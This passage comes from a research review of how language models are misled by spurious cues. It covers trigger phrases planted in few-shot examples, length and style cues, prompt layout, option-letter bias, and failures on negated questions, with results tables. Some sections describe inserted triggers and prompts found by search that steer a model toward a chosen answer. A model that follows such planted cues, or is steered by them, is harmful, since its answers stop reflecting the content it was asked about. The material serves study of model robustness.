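| OPT model (weights) | Original accuracy | Drop with trigger word | Drop with trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
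| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The drop hardly depends on model size when the trigger is a sentence, and when it is a word, the trend comes almost entirely from the largest model. In another test, the models had to find the name of a film's director. The prompt examples had a trigger on both sides of the director's name, but the test items had it around an actor's name. With a trigger word, the drop shrank from 15.6 points in the smallest OPT model to 6.6 in the largest. The study is strong evidence that irrelevant text can become a cue, but it doesn't establish that larger models are more vulnerable.

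The trigger was most harmful at the end of the text, next to the label, and least harmful when its position varied at random. Writing style could also act as a trigger, for example when the examples with one label imitated Shakespeare. This is a more realistic danger than a stray sentence, since examples from different sources often differ in style.

Most surprisingly, in prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four. A learner that weighed the evidence for the rule "this trigger means Positive" should have done worse with four, because four cases support the rule better than one. Copying by induction heads could explain the result, because a trigger that occurs in only one example makes that example the best match for the query. Tang and colleagues didn't examine attention heads, so this explanation is a guess.

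### Which features models prefer

Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 generally relies on sentiment over punctuation. They also tried to change such biases, for example by adding an instruction or using label words that describe the intended feature. Many of these changes had some effect, but strong biases were difficult to overturn. An instruction may therefore fail to settle an ambiguous set of examples if the model starts with a strong bias toward the unintended feature.

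A model can favour sentiment and still be less accurate when a trigger is present. With the trigger sentence, the largest OPT model still labelled between 58% and 62% of the reviews correctly, so most of its answers matched the sentiment of the review.

Length can also act as a cue, though few people would notice it when reading a prompt. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), Schoch and Ji used seven two-label datasets, including natural language inference and film reviews. Each of their prompts had 16 examples, with the longest available inputs for one label and the shortest for the other. They sorted the test items into six groups by length. Five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters did worse on items whose length didn't match the examples with the same label. For instance, when the entailment examples were short, the models missed more of the long entailment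 cases.

The effect generally appeared at about eight examples and usually grew as Schoch and Ji added more. On one inference dataset, an average length difference of about three words between examples with different labels was enough to produce it. Inserting "not" adds only one word, so length probably matters little when the plain and negated versions of a question are otherwise identical. A longer phrase such as "it is not true that" adds five words, so a model could also learn a length rule from a prompt in which all the negated examples have the same label.

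More examples thus made the length cue stronger, whereas Tang and colleagues found that the harm from a trigger sentence generally decreased between two and eight examples. The kind of cue may explain the difference, because a model can match an exact phrase to a single earlier example but needs several examples to tell which lengths go with which label. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Schoch and Ji compared OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights and found no consistent relation between size and length bias.

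### Does the problem grow or shrink with scale?

In the first results for Hindsight Neglect, larger models seemed simply to perform worse. Small models answered more or less at random. Accuracy fell below chance once training reached around 10^22 arithmetic operations, and it fell steeply in the models from DeepMind and Anthropic. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this happened because the small models could neither do the task nor pick up the misleading pattern, while the larger ones could use the pattern.

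*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Tay and Le, 2022) then tested PaLM models of up to 540 billion weights on the four winning tasks of the contest's first round. It reported that performance on some tasks first fell and then recovered as the models grew, a pattern it called U-shaped scaling. Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that the first version of the paper had changed several prompts. Some tasks had gained a solved example, which could be a large hint. Another had lost some of its examples, although the misleading examples caused the inverse scaling.

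Wei and colleagues reran the tests with the contest's exact prompts. The number of U-shaped tasks fell from three to two, but Hindsight Neglect was still one of them. Their revised paper gives results for the original ten examples and for a modified prompt with three examples.

| PaLM model (weights) | Training operations | Accuracy, ten examples | Accuracy, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 46% | 50% |
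| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 21% | 22% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% | 33% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 88% | 100% |

The revision settled the factual dispute about this task. In the PaLM series, performance falls and then recovers with the original prompt, and Perez accepted the new set-up. His objection was still justified, because one of the three reported recoveries disappeared with the original prompt. That was the recovery on NeQA, the contest's dataset of negated questions.

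The two columns of accuracy figures are also consistent with the likelihood calculation. If matching examples don't help to choose between the rules, three should mislead about as much as ten, and for the three smaller models the results differ by at most 4 points. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt with three examples was also worded differently.

It is less clear why accuracy recovers. Wei and colleagues speculate that medium-sized models can manage only the easier task of checking who won money, while the largest can ignore that and work out the expected value. Lack of ability can't be the whole explanation, because the 62-billion-parameter model scored 33% with three ordinary examples but 99% when the examples included intermediate reasoning. Perhaps it could do the calculation only when it wrote out the steps, or perhaps the written reasoning made clear which rule the examples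 were meant to illustrate.

GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect, which fits the idea of a recovery. This result is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because McKenzie and colleagues did not know how much compute GPT-4's training took or whether the tested version had been further trained on human feedback. Still, these results rule out the prediction that larger models must keep getting worse at this task.

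### Measurements on newer models

A model that does well on Hindsight Neglect may still be misled by other kinds of examples. Chua and colleagues also introduced a test called "spurious few-shot squares", in which a black square (■) marks the correct option in each prompt example but a wrong option in the query. Even when reasoning step by step, GPT-3.5 chose the marked wrong option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the prompt contained no such cue, and its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 28.2%. In the answers that Chua and colleagues checked by hand, the reasoning never mentioned the squares.

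The square is an unusually strong cue. A person who saw it beside every correct answer might well assume it marks the correct answer and rely on it for the last question too. A model that follows the square has picked up a real regularity in the prompt, but it errs by giving that regularity more weight than the content of the question.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, repeated the squares and hindsight tests on five open models released in 2024, each trained to follow instructions and with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Gupta and colleagues describe the squares cue as the word "squares" at the end of the questions. This seems to be a slip, because Chua and colleagues, whose test they used, describe a symbol. Imran, Gupta and colleagues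 (2026) also describe a symbol in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, a study of training models to ignore such cues.

The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly without the misleading cue. It shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer that the cue favoured, leaving out cases where it switched to another wrong answer.

| Model | Followed the square | Followed the outcome of the bet |
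|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65% of 3,021 | no usable questions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% of 1,430 | 33 of 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 55% of 1,671 | 75 of 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% of 1,560 | 0 of 88 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27% of 2,814 | 8 of 22 |

Every model followed the square in at least a quarter of these cases, and three did so in more than half. The hindsight figures are much less reliable because they come from few questions. They also show that a model's susceptibility to one cue is a poor guide to its susceptibility to another, since OLMo followed the square about half the time but never followed the outcome of the bet.

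Gupta and colleagues also tested the base version of each model. All but Qwen's rarely followed any of the study's seven kinds of cue, and the researchers conclude that training after pretraining largely creates the susceptibility. This conclusion is doubtful for misleading examples. The OPT models that followed Tang and colleagues' triggers were base models, and so were most of the models that failed Hindsight Neglect in the contest. The new hindsight results also look odd, because four different base models each had exactly 81 usable questions and followed the outcome in none of them. A model that always gave the same letter would produce this pattern, because the test would count its unchanging answer as resistance.

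These tests leave out the largest current models, so they can't show how common the problem is in the strongest systems. Examples can also make a very small model less accurate than it is without any. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) tested a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights on questions such as where a lake lies if someone is walking south along its east shore. The benchmark has six question templates. With 16 correct examples of the lake template in the prompt, accuracy on the other five fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. Guessing among the eight directions would give 12.5%, but without examples the model often just repeated a direction from the question.

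The 16 examples clearly lowered accuracy, but probably not through the rigid shortcut that Andreakis and colleagues say the model learned from the single template. In the lake questions, the answer is always the opposite of the shore's direction. For example, the lake lies to the west of someone on its east shore. The same rule works for three of the other five templates and fails only for two about the sea around an island, so a model that had learned it from the prompt would have scored about 60%. Accuracy also fell, from 7.40% to 2.60%, in another of the paper's tests, where the examples were not limited to one template.

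Fine-tuning on the lake template did teach the model that rule. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on the three templates where the rule works but scored 0% on the two about islands, where it gave the opposite of the correct direction.

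## How layout, option letters and wording shift answers

Even when a prompt has balanced labels and no misleading examples, its layout can change a model's answers. Adding a colon after "Answer", using capitals or reordering the options doesn't alter the question, but it can change accuracy by tens of points. Part of the measured effect, however, comes from how researchers score the answers.

### FormatSpread

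*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that estimates how much a model's accuracy varies between layouts with the same meaning. A small grammar defines the layouts. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. Other rules join fields with spaces, line breaks or marks such as "||", and build lists of options numbered "(A)", "(B)" or "I.", "II.". Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same structure and field names and differ only in separators, spacing, capitals or numbering. Replacing "Passage" with "Text" would therefore create a layout that is not equivalent.

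Testing every layout on every item would be expensive. FormatSpread therefore treats the layouts like slot machines with unknown payouts and spends most of its tests on the promising ones:

1. It draws a random sample of equivalent layouts and keeps the prompt examples and their order fixed.
2. It describes what it knows about each layout's accuracy with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. At first, this is centred on x, the accuracy of the task's original layout, using the parameters 5x/(1−x) and 5. If x is 0.6, they are 7.5 and 5.
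3. In each round, it draws a random value from every layout's distribution and tests the layout with the highest value on a small batch of new items. It adds the number of correct answers to the first parameter and the number of wrong answers to the second. With 15 correct answers out of 20, the parameters become 22.5 and 10, and the estimated accuracy rises from 60% to 69%.
4. After using half its budget, it searches for the worst layout in the same way, picking the lowest value each time.
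5. It reports the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts.

With a budget of 51,200 tests for 320 layouts, this method came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the tests equally among the layouts came within four.

Sclar and colleagues compared prompt layouts on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten layouts per task, the median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points across several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. With 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 87.6 and 56.2 points, respectively. Larger models, more prompt examples and instruction training did not eliminate these differences. Two ordinary layouts will usually differ by less, because the spread compares the extremes and tends to grow as more layouts are tested.

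Some very small changes had large effects:

| Change to the layout | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Change "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The second and third rows show that the same kind of change can help on one task and hurt on another. Layouts that worked well for one model also often didn't work well for another. When one layout beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

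The result in the first row also depends heavily on the scoring method. These figures come from ranking the possible answers by probability. Sclar and colleagues also checked whether the text a model wrote began with the correct answer. By that measure, what seems to be the same pair of layouts came out in the opposite order, with 61.2% for the version with colons and 33.2% for the version without. A model that usually writes the correct answer probably knows it, so the 4.3% may reflect the scoring method more than the model's understanding.

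### Measurements on newer models

Later studies found large effects in newer models too. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the prompt examples. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Best character | Worst character | Average over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
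| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (a closing bracket) | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% |

GPT-4o has the widest range, but its average is much closer to its best score than to its worst, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice. The effect also varies by test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models had ranges of only 2 to 10 points.

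The separator may affect how well a model finds the relevant prompt example. In a task where Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a word in a list, accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Replacing a space with a line break raised the attention score for the correct entry by 25%. This fits the account in which attention heads copy from earlier examples, although Su and colleagues did not identify particular heads.

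In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was about half a point.

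*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) found a similar problem with answers that a program has to extract. Across seven tasks and five output formats, the average gap between the best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. When Phi-4 had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, it began 85.3% of its replies with markup that opens a code block. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies and counted the rest as wrong. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which may have cut some off before the answer.

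Individual answers can vary even when the average is stable. In Hua and colleagues' check by human readers, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share was only 52%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, likewise found that 54% of the variability on individual items came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular item. On ANLI, a natural language inference test, the share was above 70%. A researcher who compares a plain question with its negated version should therefore use the same template for both, because a new template could change the answer even if "not" had no effect.

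Rewording can also affect more recent commercial models. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models bid in simulated auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Claude Sonnet 5 did so until the experimenters restated the rules. Its bids then missed that value by 8.7 on average, while GPT-5's bids didn't change. This was a strategic task without fixed options, so the result doesn't show how much rewording would affect a negation test.

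### Option letters and positions

In multiple-choice questions, a model may prefer a letter or a position in the list whatever the option says. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. With "heat" under A, the model answered A, which looks like a correct answer. But it also answered A when the experimenters moved the options around:

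| Option under A | Position of "heat" | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | B | 56% | 44% |
| solar | C | 56% | 44% |
| light | D | 68% | 32% |

The model gave nearly all the probability to the correct answer, "heat", and whichever option was labelled A, and almost none to the other two options. In the first two rows, the log-odds of A over "heat" are only 0.24, so a small bias toward A was enough to change the answer.

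Swapping the options separates a model's preference for the letter A from its preference for the answer listed under it. In the invented beagle example, the log-odds of "pigeon" over "dog" were −0.9 with "dog" under A and −0.1 with "pigeon" under A. If the two preferences add, the content preference is the average of these values, −0.5, and the preference for the letter is half their difference, 0.4.

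This method cannot show whether the letter or the position influences the answer, because A always comes first. *PageRecall* (2026) describes this ambiguity in a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions. Its developers asked each question with three arrangements of the options and took a majority vote, which corrected two answers in a separate set of questions. To separate the two influences, they would also have had to change the letters, for instance by labelling the last option A.

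Researchers disagree about whether an option's letter or its position has more influence on answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the letter mattered more. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which used legal questions, the position mattered more. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models asked to write multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. Both letter and position seem to have an influence, and their relative strength probably depends on the model and the task.

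Accuracy can drop after reordering even when a model has no preference for a letter or position. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models did best on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, when the options were in their published order. The paper attributes this to positional bias, but exposure to the test during training could produce the same result.

Models that reason at length before answering may be less affected. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that these models' accuracy depended less on where the relevant document appeared among several others. The experiment moved documents rather than answer options, so it is only indirect evidence about multiple-choice questions.

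### Can irrelevant text steer a model?

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions that had nothing to do with a task but still changed how a model did it. The model Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 candidate prompts on topics such as rituals and personas, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "number" and "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers tested the candidates on training questions, had the model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. They then used separate questions to choose the final prompt and measure its effect.

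The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions. The first column gives the accuracy of the best of seven general-purpose prompts, such as a request to reason step by step. PromptWizard is a program that searches for prompts related to the task.

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
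| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

PromptWizard is the fairer comparison because the general prompts weren't found through a search. The unrelated prompts did better than PromptWizard with three models and about as well with the fourth. Even prompts made mostly of gibberish matched the readable ones on GPQA with Qwen3.5-27B, at about 55% accuracy. The gibberish prompts kept a few English words about the answer's format, which may account for some of the benefit. The comparison also didn't test the models with no added prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy is due to the unrelated text.

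The unrelated prompts could also hurt performance. OLMo scored only 14.2% on school mathematics problems with a prompt the search had found for medical questions, compared with 89.7% with the prompt found for mathematics.

In another experiment, Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts that made a model choose option A. On OpenBookQA, the science questions from which NeQA was made, Llama-3.2-1B chose A 81.5% of the time with such a prompt, but only 35.2% of the time with the direct instruction "Always pick the first answer". The prompts were partly relevant, because the researchers had asked for themes of being first. When gibberish replaced them on GPQA, the share of A answers from Qwen3.5-27B fell from 99.7% to 56.7%. The experiment is good evidence that indirect hints can control the choice of letter, but weaker evidence that meaningless text can.

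### When a negation test measures a letter preference

These preferences can make a model seem to misunderstand negation. Suppose a test has two options, and the correct answer to every plain question is A. Inserting "not" makes B correct every time. A model that always chooses A will score 100% on the plain questions and 0% on the negated ones, the same scores as a model that knows the subject but ignores "not".

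Asking each negated question twice, with the options in both orders, separates the two cases:

| What the model does | Accuracy when A is correct | Accuracy when B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Understands "not" | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores "not" | 0% | 0% |
| Always chooses A | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

If a model's choice of letter doesn't depend on the content, the two accuracies must add up to 100%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* uses the same rule for questions with four options. A total of 100% doesn't prove that the model ignores the content, since a model that understands half the negations and ignores the other half would also score 50% in both columns. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to look at the pairs of answers to individual questions.

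Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. In Modus Tollens, another winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from two statements. In one item, the statements are that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. The conclusion that he doesn't have a pet is valid, so the correct answer is "Yes", as it is for all 1,236 items in the dataset.

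In most of the model series, small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have learned a common human reasoning error from their training text. They also acknowledge that the identical labels probably explain why the scores are so extreme, because a preference for one answer affects every item the same way. If the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" fall from slightly above zero to slightly below on every item, accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, even though the model's reasoning may hardly have changed.

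The high scores are just as hard to interpret. The small models may have preferred "Yes" without following the argument, and GPT-4's nearly perfect score doesn't by itself prove that it reasoned correctly. A better test would include invalid arguments with the same negation words. For example, the first statement could say that John has a pet if he has a dog. Not having a dog would then no longer show that he has no pet, so the correct answer would be "No". If half the items were invalid, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

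## How word associations from pretraining outweigh "not"

Balancing the labels and swapping the options can cancel a model's preference for a letter or for "Yes", but neither removes the effect of word associations. Because "birds" and "fly" often occur together in training text, "fly" remains a likely word in almost any sentence about birds, even one that begins "Birds cannot".

### "Birds cannot fly"

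Kassner and Schütze (2019) provided early evidence in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They inserted negation words into fill-in-the-blank statements of fact and compared the words that several models ranked highest. The table shows results for BERT-large, a model trained to fill in blanks. The percentages are converted from rounded log-probabilities, assuming these are natural logarithms.

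| Statement | Top word in plain form | Top word in negated form |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can / cannot ___ | fly (61%) | fly (74%) |
| A beagle is / is not a type of ___ | dog (90%) | dog (82%) |
| Platonism is / is not named after ___ | Plato (22%) | Plato (79%) |
| Lexus is / is not owned by ___ | Toyota (25%) | Ferrari (37%) |

In two of these cases, negation made the wrong word more probable, possibly because BERT learned to predict text, not to judge whether it is true. People write "cannot fly" about penguins and ostriches, but they have little reason to write that birds cannot read.

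On Kassner and Schütze's largest set, with about 20,000 facts, BERT-large gave the same top word to the plain and negated versions of a statement 45% of the time, compared with 89% for ELMo, an older model. Kassner and Schütze conclude that the models mostly ignore negation and choose words that often occur with the subject, which is somewhat too strong for BERT.

They also tested "misprimes", misleading words placed before a statement. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large answered "talk". On the statements from the same large set that the model had completed correctly, a plausible wrong word lowered accuracy by 60 points and a random one by 22. The plausible word still lowered accuracy by 41 points when 20 neutral sentences separated it from the statement.

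In the beagle example, this effect was much stronger than that of "not". The log-odds of "pigeon" over "dog" were −4.0 in the plain statement. Putting "Pigeon?" in front raised them by 3.9, to −0.1, whereas inserting "not" raised them by roughly 0.1 at most.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in training text. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of plain and negated sentences. It correctly completed about 90% of the negated sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones. It did equally badly on new plain sentences, so the experiment is weak evidence about negation in particular. A version fine-tuned to label sentences true or false labeled every new sentence correctly.

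### Repeating the affirmative sentence

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested models that generate text from left to right, including GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. A typical item was "An expectorant isn't a type of ___", with a list of wrong completions such as "medicine". They scored each model by how much of the combined probability of its top predictions went to words on the list. If the top five words had a combined probability of 50%, and "medicine" was the only listed word among them and had 10%, the score would be 0.2.

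The scores stayed below 0.15 but rose with model size, so larger models made more of the listed errors. This doesn't prove they were worse at negation. A small model may avoid "medicine" because it hasn't learned that an expectorant is a medicine.

The errors became much more frequent when the affirmative sentence came before the negated one, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ___". Joining the two sentences with "Therefore" didn't help. Truong and colleagues then replaced "expectorant" with a meaningless placeholder in both sentences, and the models repeated "medicine" even more often. Word association can't explain this result, because the prompt no longer named anything associated with medicine. The models were probably copying the word from the previous sentence.

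In a few-shot prompt, an example without negation could do similar harm if it has the same subject as a negated query, because it puts the wrong answer in the prompt, where the model can copy it. Both studies' measurements are now out of date, since far more capable models have replaced the ones they tested.

### NeQA and the effect of model size

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built most of NeQA, the dataset that contains the beagle question, from Kassner and Schütze's negated statements. The two options for each of these items are the correct answer to the question without the negation and the misleading word from its misprime. For example, "Child wants?", with the answer "love" and the misprime "Marriage?", became "Child does not want? A. love B. marriage". The correct answer is B, though the question is awkward English.

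They made another 500 questions from OpenBookQA using rules such as changing "is" to "isn't" or "able" to "unable". After balancing the answer letters and checking the items by hand, they had 1,718 questions.

Without examples in the prompt, three of the four model families tested did worse on NeQA as the models grew. When the prompt included a hint, GPT-3's performance first fell and then rose with size. When the prompt included solved examples with written reasoning, all four families improved with size.

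To explain these patterns, Zhang and colleagues split the task into answering the plain question and registering the negation. A short calculation shows how the two parts combine. Let q be the probability that a model would answer the plain question correctly, and u the probability that it registers "not" and therefore switches to the other option. If the two are independent, then with two options:

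accuracy = qu + (1 − q)(1 − u)

The first product covers cases where the model would answer the plain question correctly and switches its answer when "not" is added. The second covers cases where it would answer the plain question incorrectly and fails to switch, so the two errors cancel. If q = 0.6 and u = 0.1, accuracy is 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42. With the same u, a model that answers more plain questions correctly, with q = 0.9, scores only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If q = 0.95 and u = 0.9, accuracy is 0.86.

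The formula can also be written as:

accuracy − 0.5 = 2(q − 0.5)(u − 0.5)

If a model does better than chance on the plain questions, its accuracy on the negated ones is therefore below 50% whenever u is below 0.5, and more knowledge lowers it further. Once u passes 0.5, more knowledge raises accuracy. The same growth in knowledge can produce any of the three curves, depending on when u passes 0.5. The values of q and u here are invented.

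| Model size | q | Accuracy if u stays at 0.1 | Accuracy if u goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Accuracy if u stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 42% | 42% | 58% |
| Medium | 0.75 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Large | 0.90 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Largest | 0.95 | 14% | 86% | 86% |
| Curve | | Falling | U-shaped | Rising |

The measurements for GPT-3 and its instruction-trained successors are consistent with this explanation. Accuracy on the plain questions rose steadily with model size, while the ability to tell plain from negated questions stayed low and then jumped, at a smaller size when the prompt was stronger. A similar effect of the prompt could explain why the largest PaLM model recovered on NeQA only when the researchers modified the contest's prompt.

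Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 test questions from a group whose plain versions larger models answered better. This made the falling curves easier to find, because q was bound to rise with model size, and if u is low, a rising q lowers accuracy. Splitting accuracy into q and u also doesn't explain why models start to respond to "not" at a particular size.

### Current models

A more recent benchmark by Yoon and colleagues draws on six existing datasets: two on general facts, two that require reasoning over supplied documents and two with questions about images. Each plain question has up to four negated versions, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After filtering out faulty questions, the researchers had 105,048 pairs, about half of which they kept for testing.

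Each model received the plain and negated questions separately. The table shows how often a model that answered the plain question correctly changed its answer when the question was negated, for four of the datasets and on average over all six.

| Model | PopQA (facts) | PhantomWiki (fictional people) | SynthWorlds (fictional facts) | GQA (images) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8% | 66.4% | 35.0% | 46.3% | 39.1% |
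| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1% | 50.4% | 42.3% | 58.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 70.1% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 39.1% | 31.6% | 61.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3% | 67.0% | 34.9% | 73.7% | 60.3% |

The Gemma models improved with size on average, so this benchmark doesn't show the inverse scaling seen in the early NeQA results. Comparisons between models are only approximate, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 54% of the plain questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B answered 33%.

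When models did change their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers, depending on the model, were of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid. The models therefore often responded sensibly to "not", but not reliably.

The six open models repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident in them, though the strength of this link varied. This suggests that q and u aren't independent, and that "not" tends to fail on the questions a model answers best without it. Suppose half the questions have q = 1 and u = 0.3, and the other half have q = 0.6 and u = 0.7. The averages are 0.8 and 0.5, so the formula predicts 50% accuracy. Applying it to each half separately gives 30% and 54%, or 42% overall.

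Models also tended to have a default answer for each type of negated question, which Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital, it will do well on Spain but badly on France. For Gemma 3 12B, negating the question changed the answer in 53% of cases when the original answer wasn't the default and in 34% when it was. The researchers trace both patterns to an internal mechanism that suppresses the original answer and promotes a preferred alternative.

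GPT-5.6 Luna graded all the answers, including its own. Its judgements of whether an answer had been repeated matched the majority of three human annotators in 98% of the cases they checked, but those cases were all answers from Gemma.

A larger uncertainty is whether the models could reason before answering. According to the paper's appendix, the open models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, but the appendix gives no reasoning settings for any model. The results may therefore describe answers given without reasoning, and they don't establish how often GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 would repeat an answer after working through the question.

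### Does the question look like a typing error?

A person who reads "What is not the capital of Spain?" might suspect a typing error and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. The benchmark does little to prevent this reading. GPT-5.6 Luna also checked the questions for grammar, clarity and scope, but it was instructed not to reject a question merely for sounding unusual. "What is never the capital of India?" passed this check.

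The link with confidence fits this objection well, because a model that assigns a high probability to Madrid has more reason to interpret the question as a request for the capital. The objection also explains why a model might repeat an answer even though it processes the word "not" correctly.

Other results fit less well with the idea that models simply ignore "not" as a mistake. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset, the answer changed less often when the original answer was also the model's favourite answer to negated questions. This shouldn't matter if models ignore "not". The evidence isn't decisive, since a favourite answer may also be one that the model gives with unusual confidence.

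RippleEdits, one of the two datasets of facts, uses unfinished statements such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___". This is an ordinary way to begin a sentence, so a typing error seems less likely, but the eight models still repeated the original answer in 47% to 86% of cases.

The objection probably explains some of the repetition, but the study can't show how much. Researchers could check by telling the model that the negation is intentional and asking for any answer that makes the statement true. If most of the repetition disappeared, the original rates would mainly reflect how models interpret odd questions.

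*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports a related problem with yes-or-no questions. Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions negated with a prefix, such as "Is it incorrect that...?", and questions negated with "not", such as "Is it not correct that...?". The paper notes that a question with "not" can sound like a request for agreement, so a model may answer "Yes" by convention and be marked wrong.

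### Instructions to give a wrong answer

Negation can also change what a model is supposed to do. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?: A Case Study with Negated Prompts*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) took 300 items from each of nine datasets and asked models for either the correct or the incorrect answer. The negated prompts used phrases such as "Generate the incorrect answer" and "an inappropriate ending" instead of the word "not".

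Larger versions of GPT-3 and OPT did better on the ordinary prompts and worse on the reversed ones, and the average of the two stayed near 50%. A model that ignores the reversal would average 50% on two-option questions, however much it knows. Three 13-year-olds did the same kind of task on three of the datasets and scored an average of 31.3 points higher than the best method for models.

Jang and colleagues conjecture that large models treat a negation word as a grammatical error, much as the reader does who sees a typo in the question about Spain, but they didn't test this. Their scoring method may also have contributed, because it ranked the options by probability. A sensible ending to a story is more probable than a silly one in most contexts, so the instruction had to overcome that difference to change the answer. The result also predates models trained much more thoroughly to follow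 instructions.

### Do models endorse forbidden actions?

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a poor man should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that the person "should" or "should not" do it. In four small open models, endorsement of the action rose from 24% with "should" to 77% with "should not".

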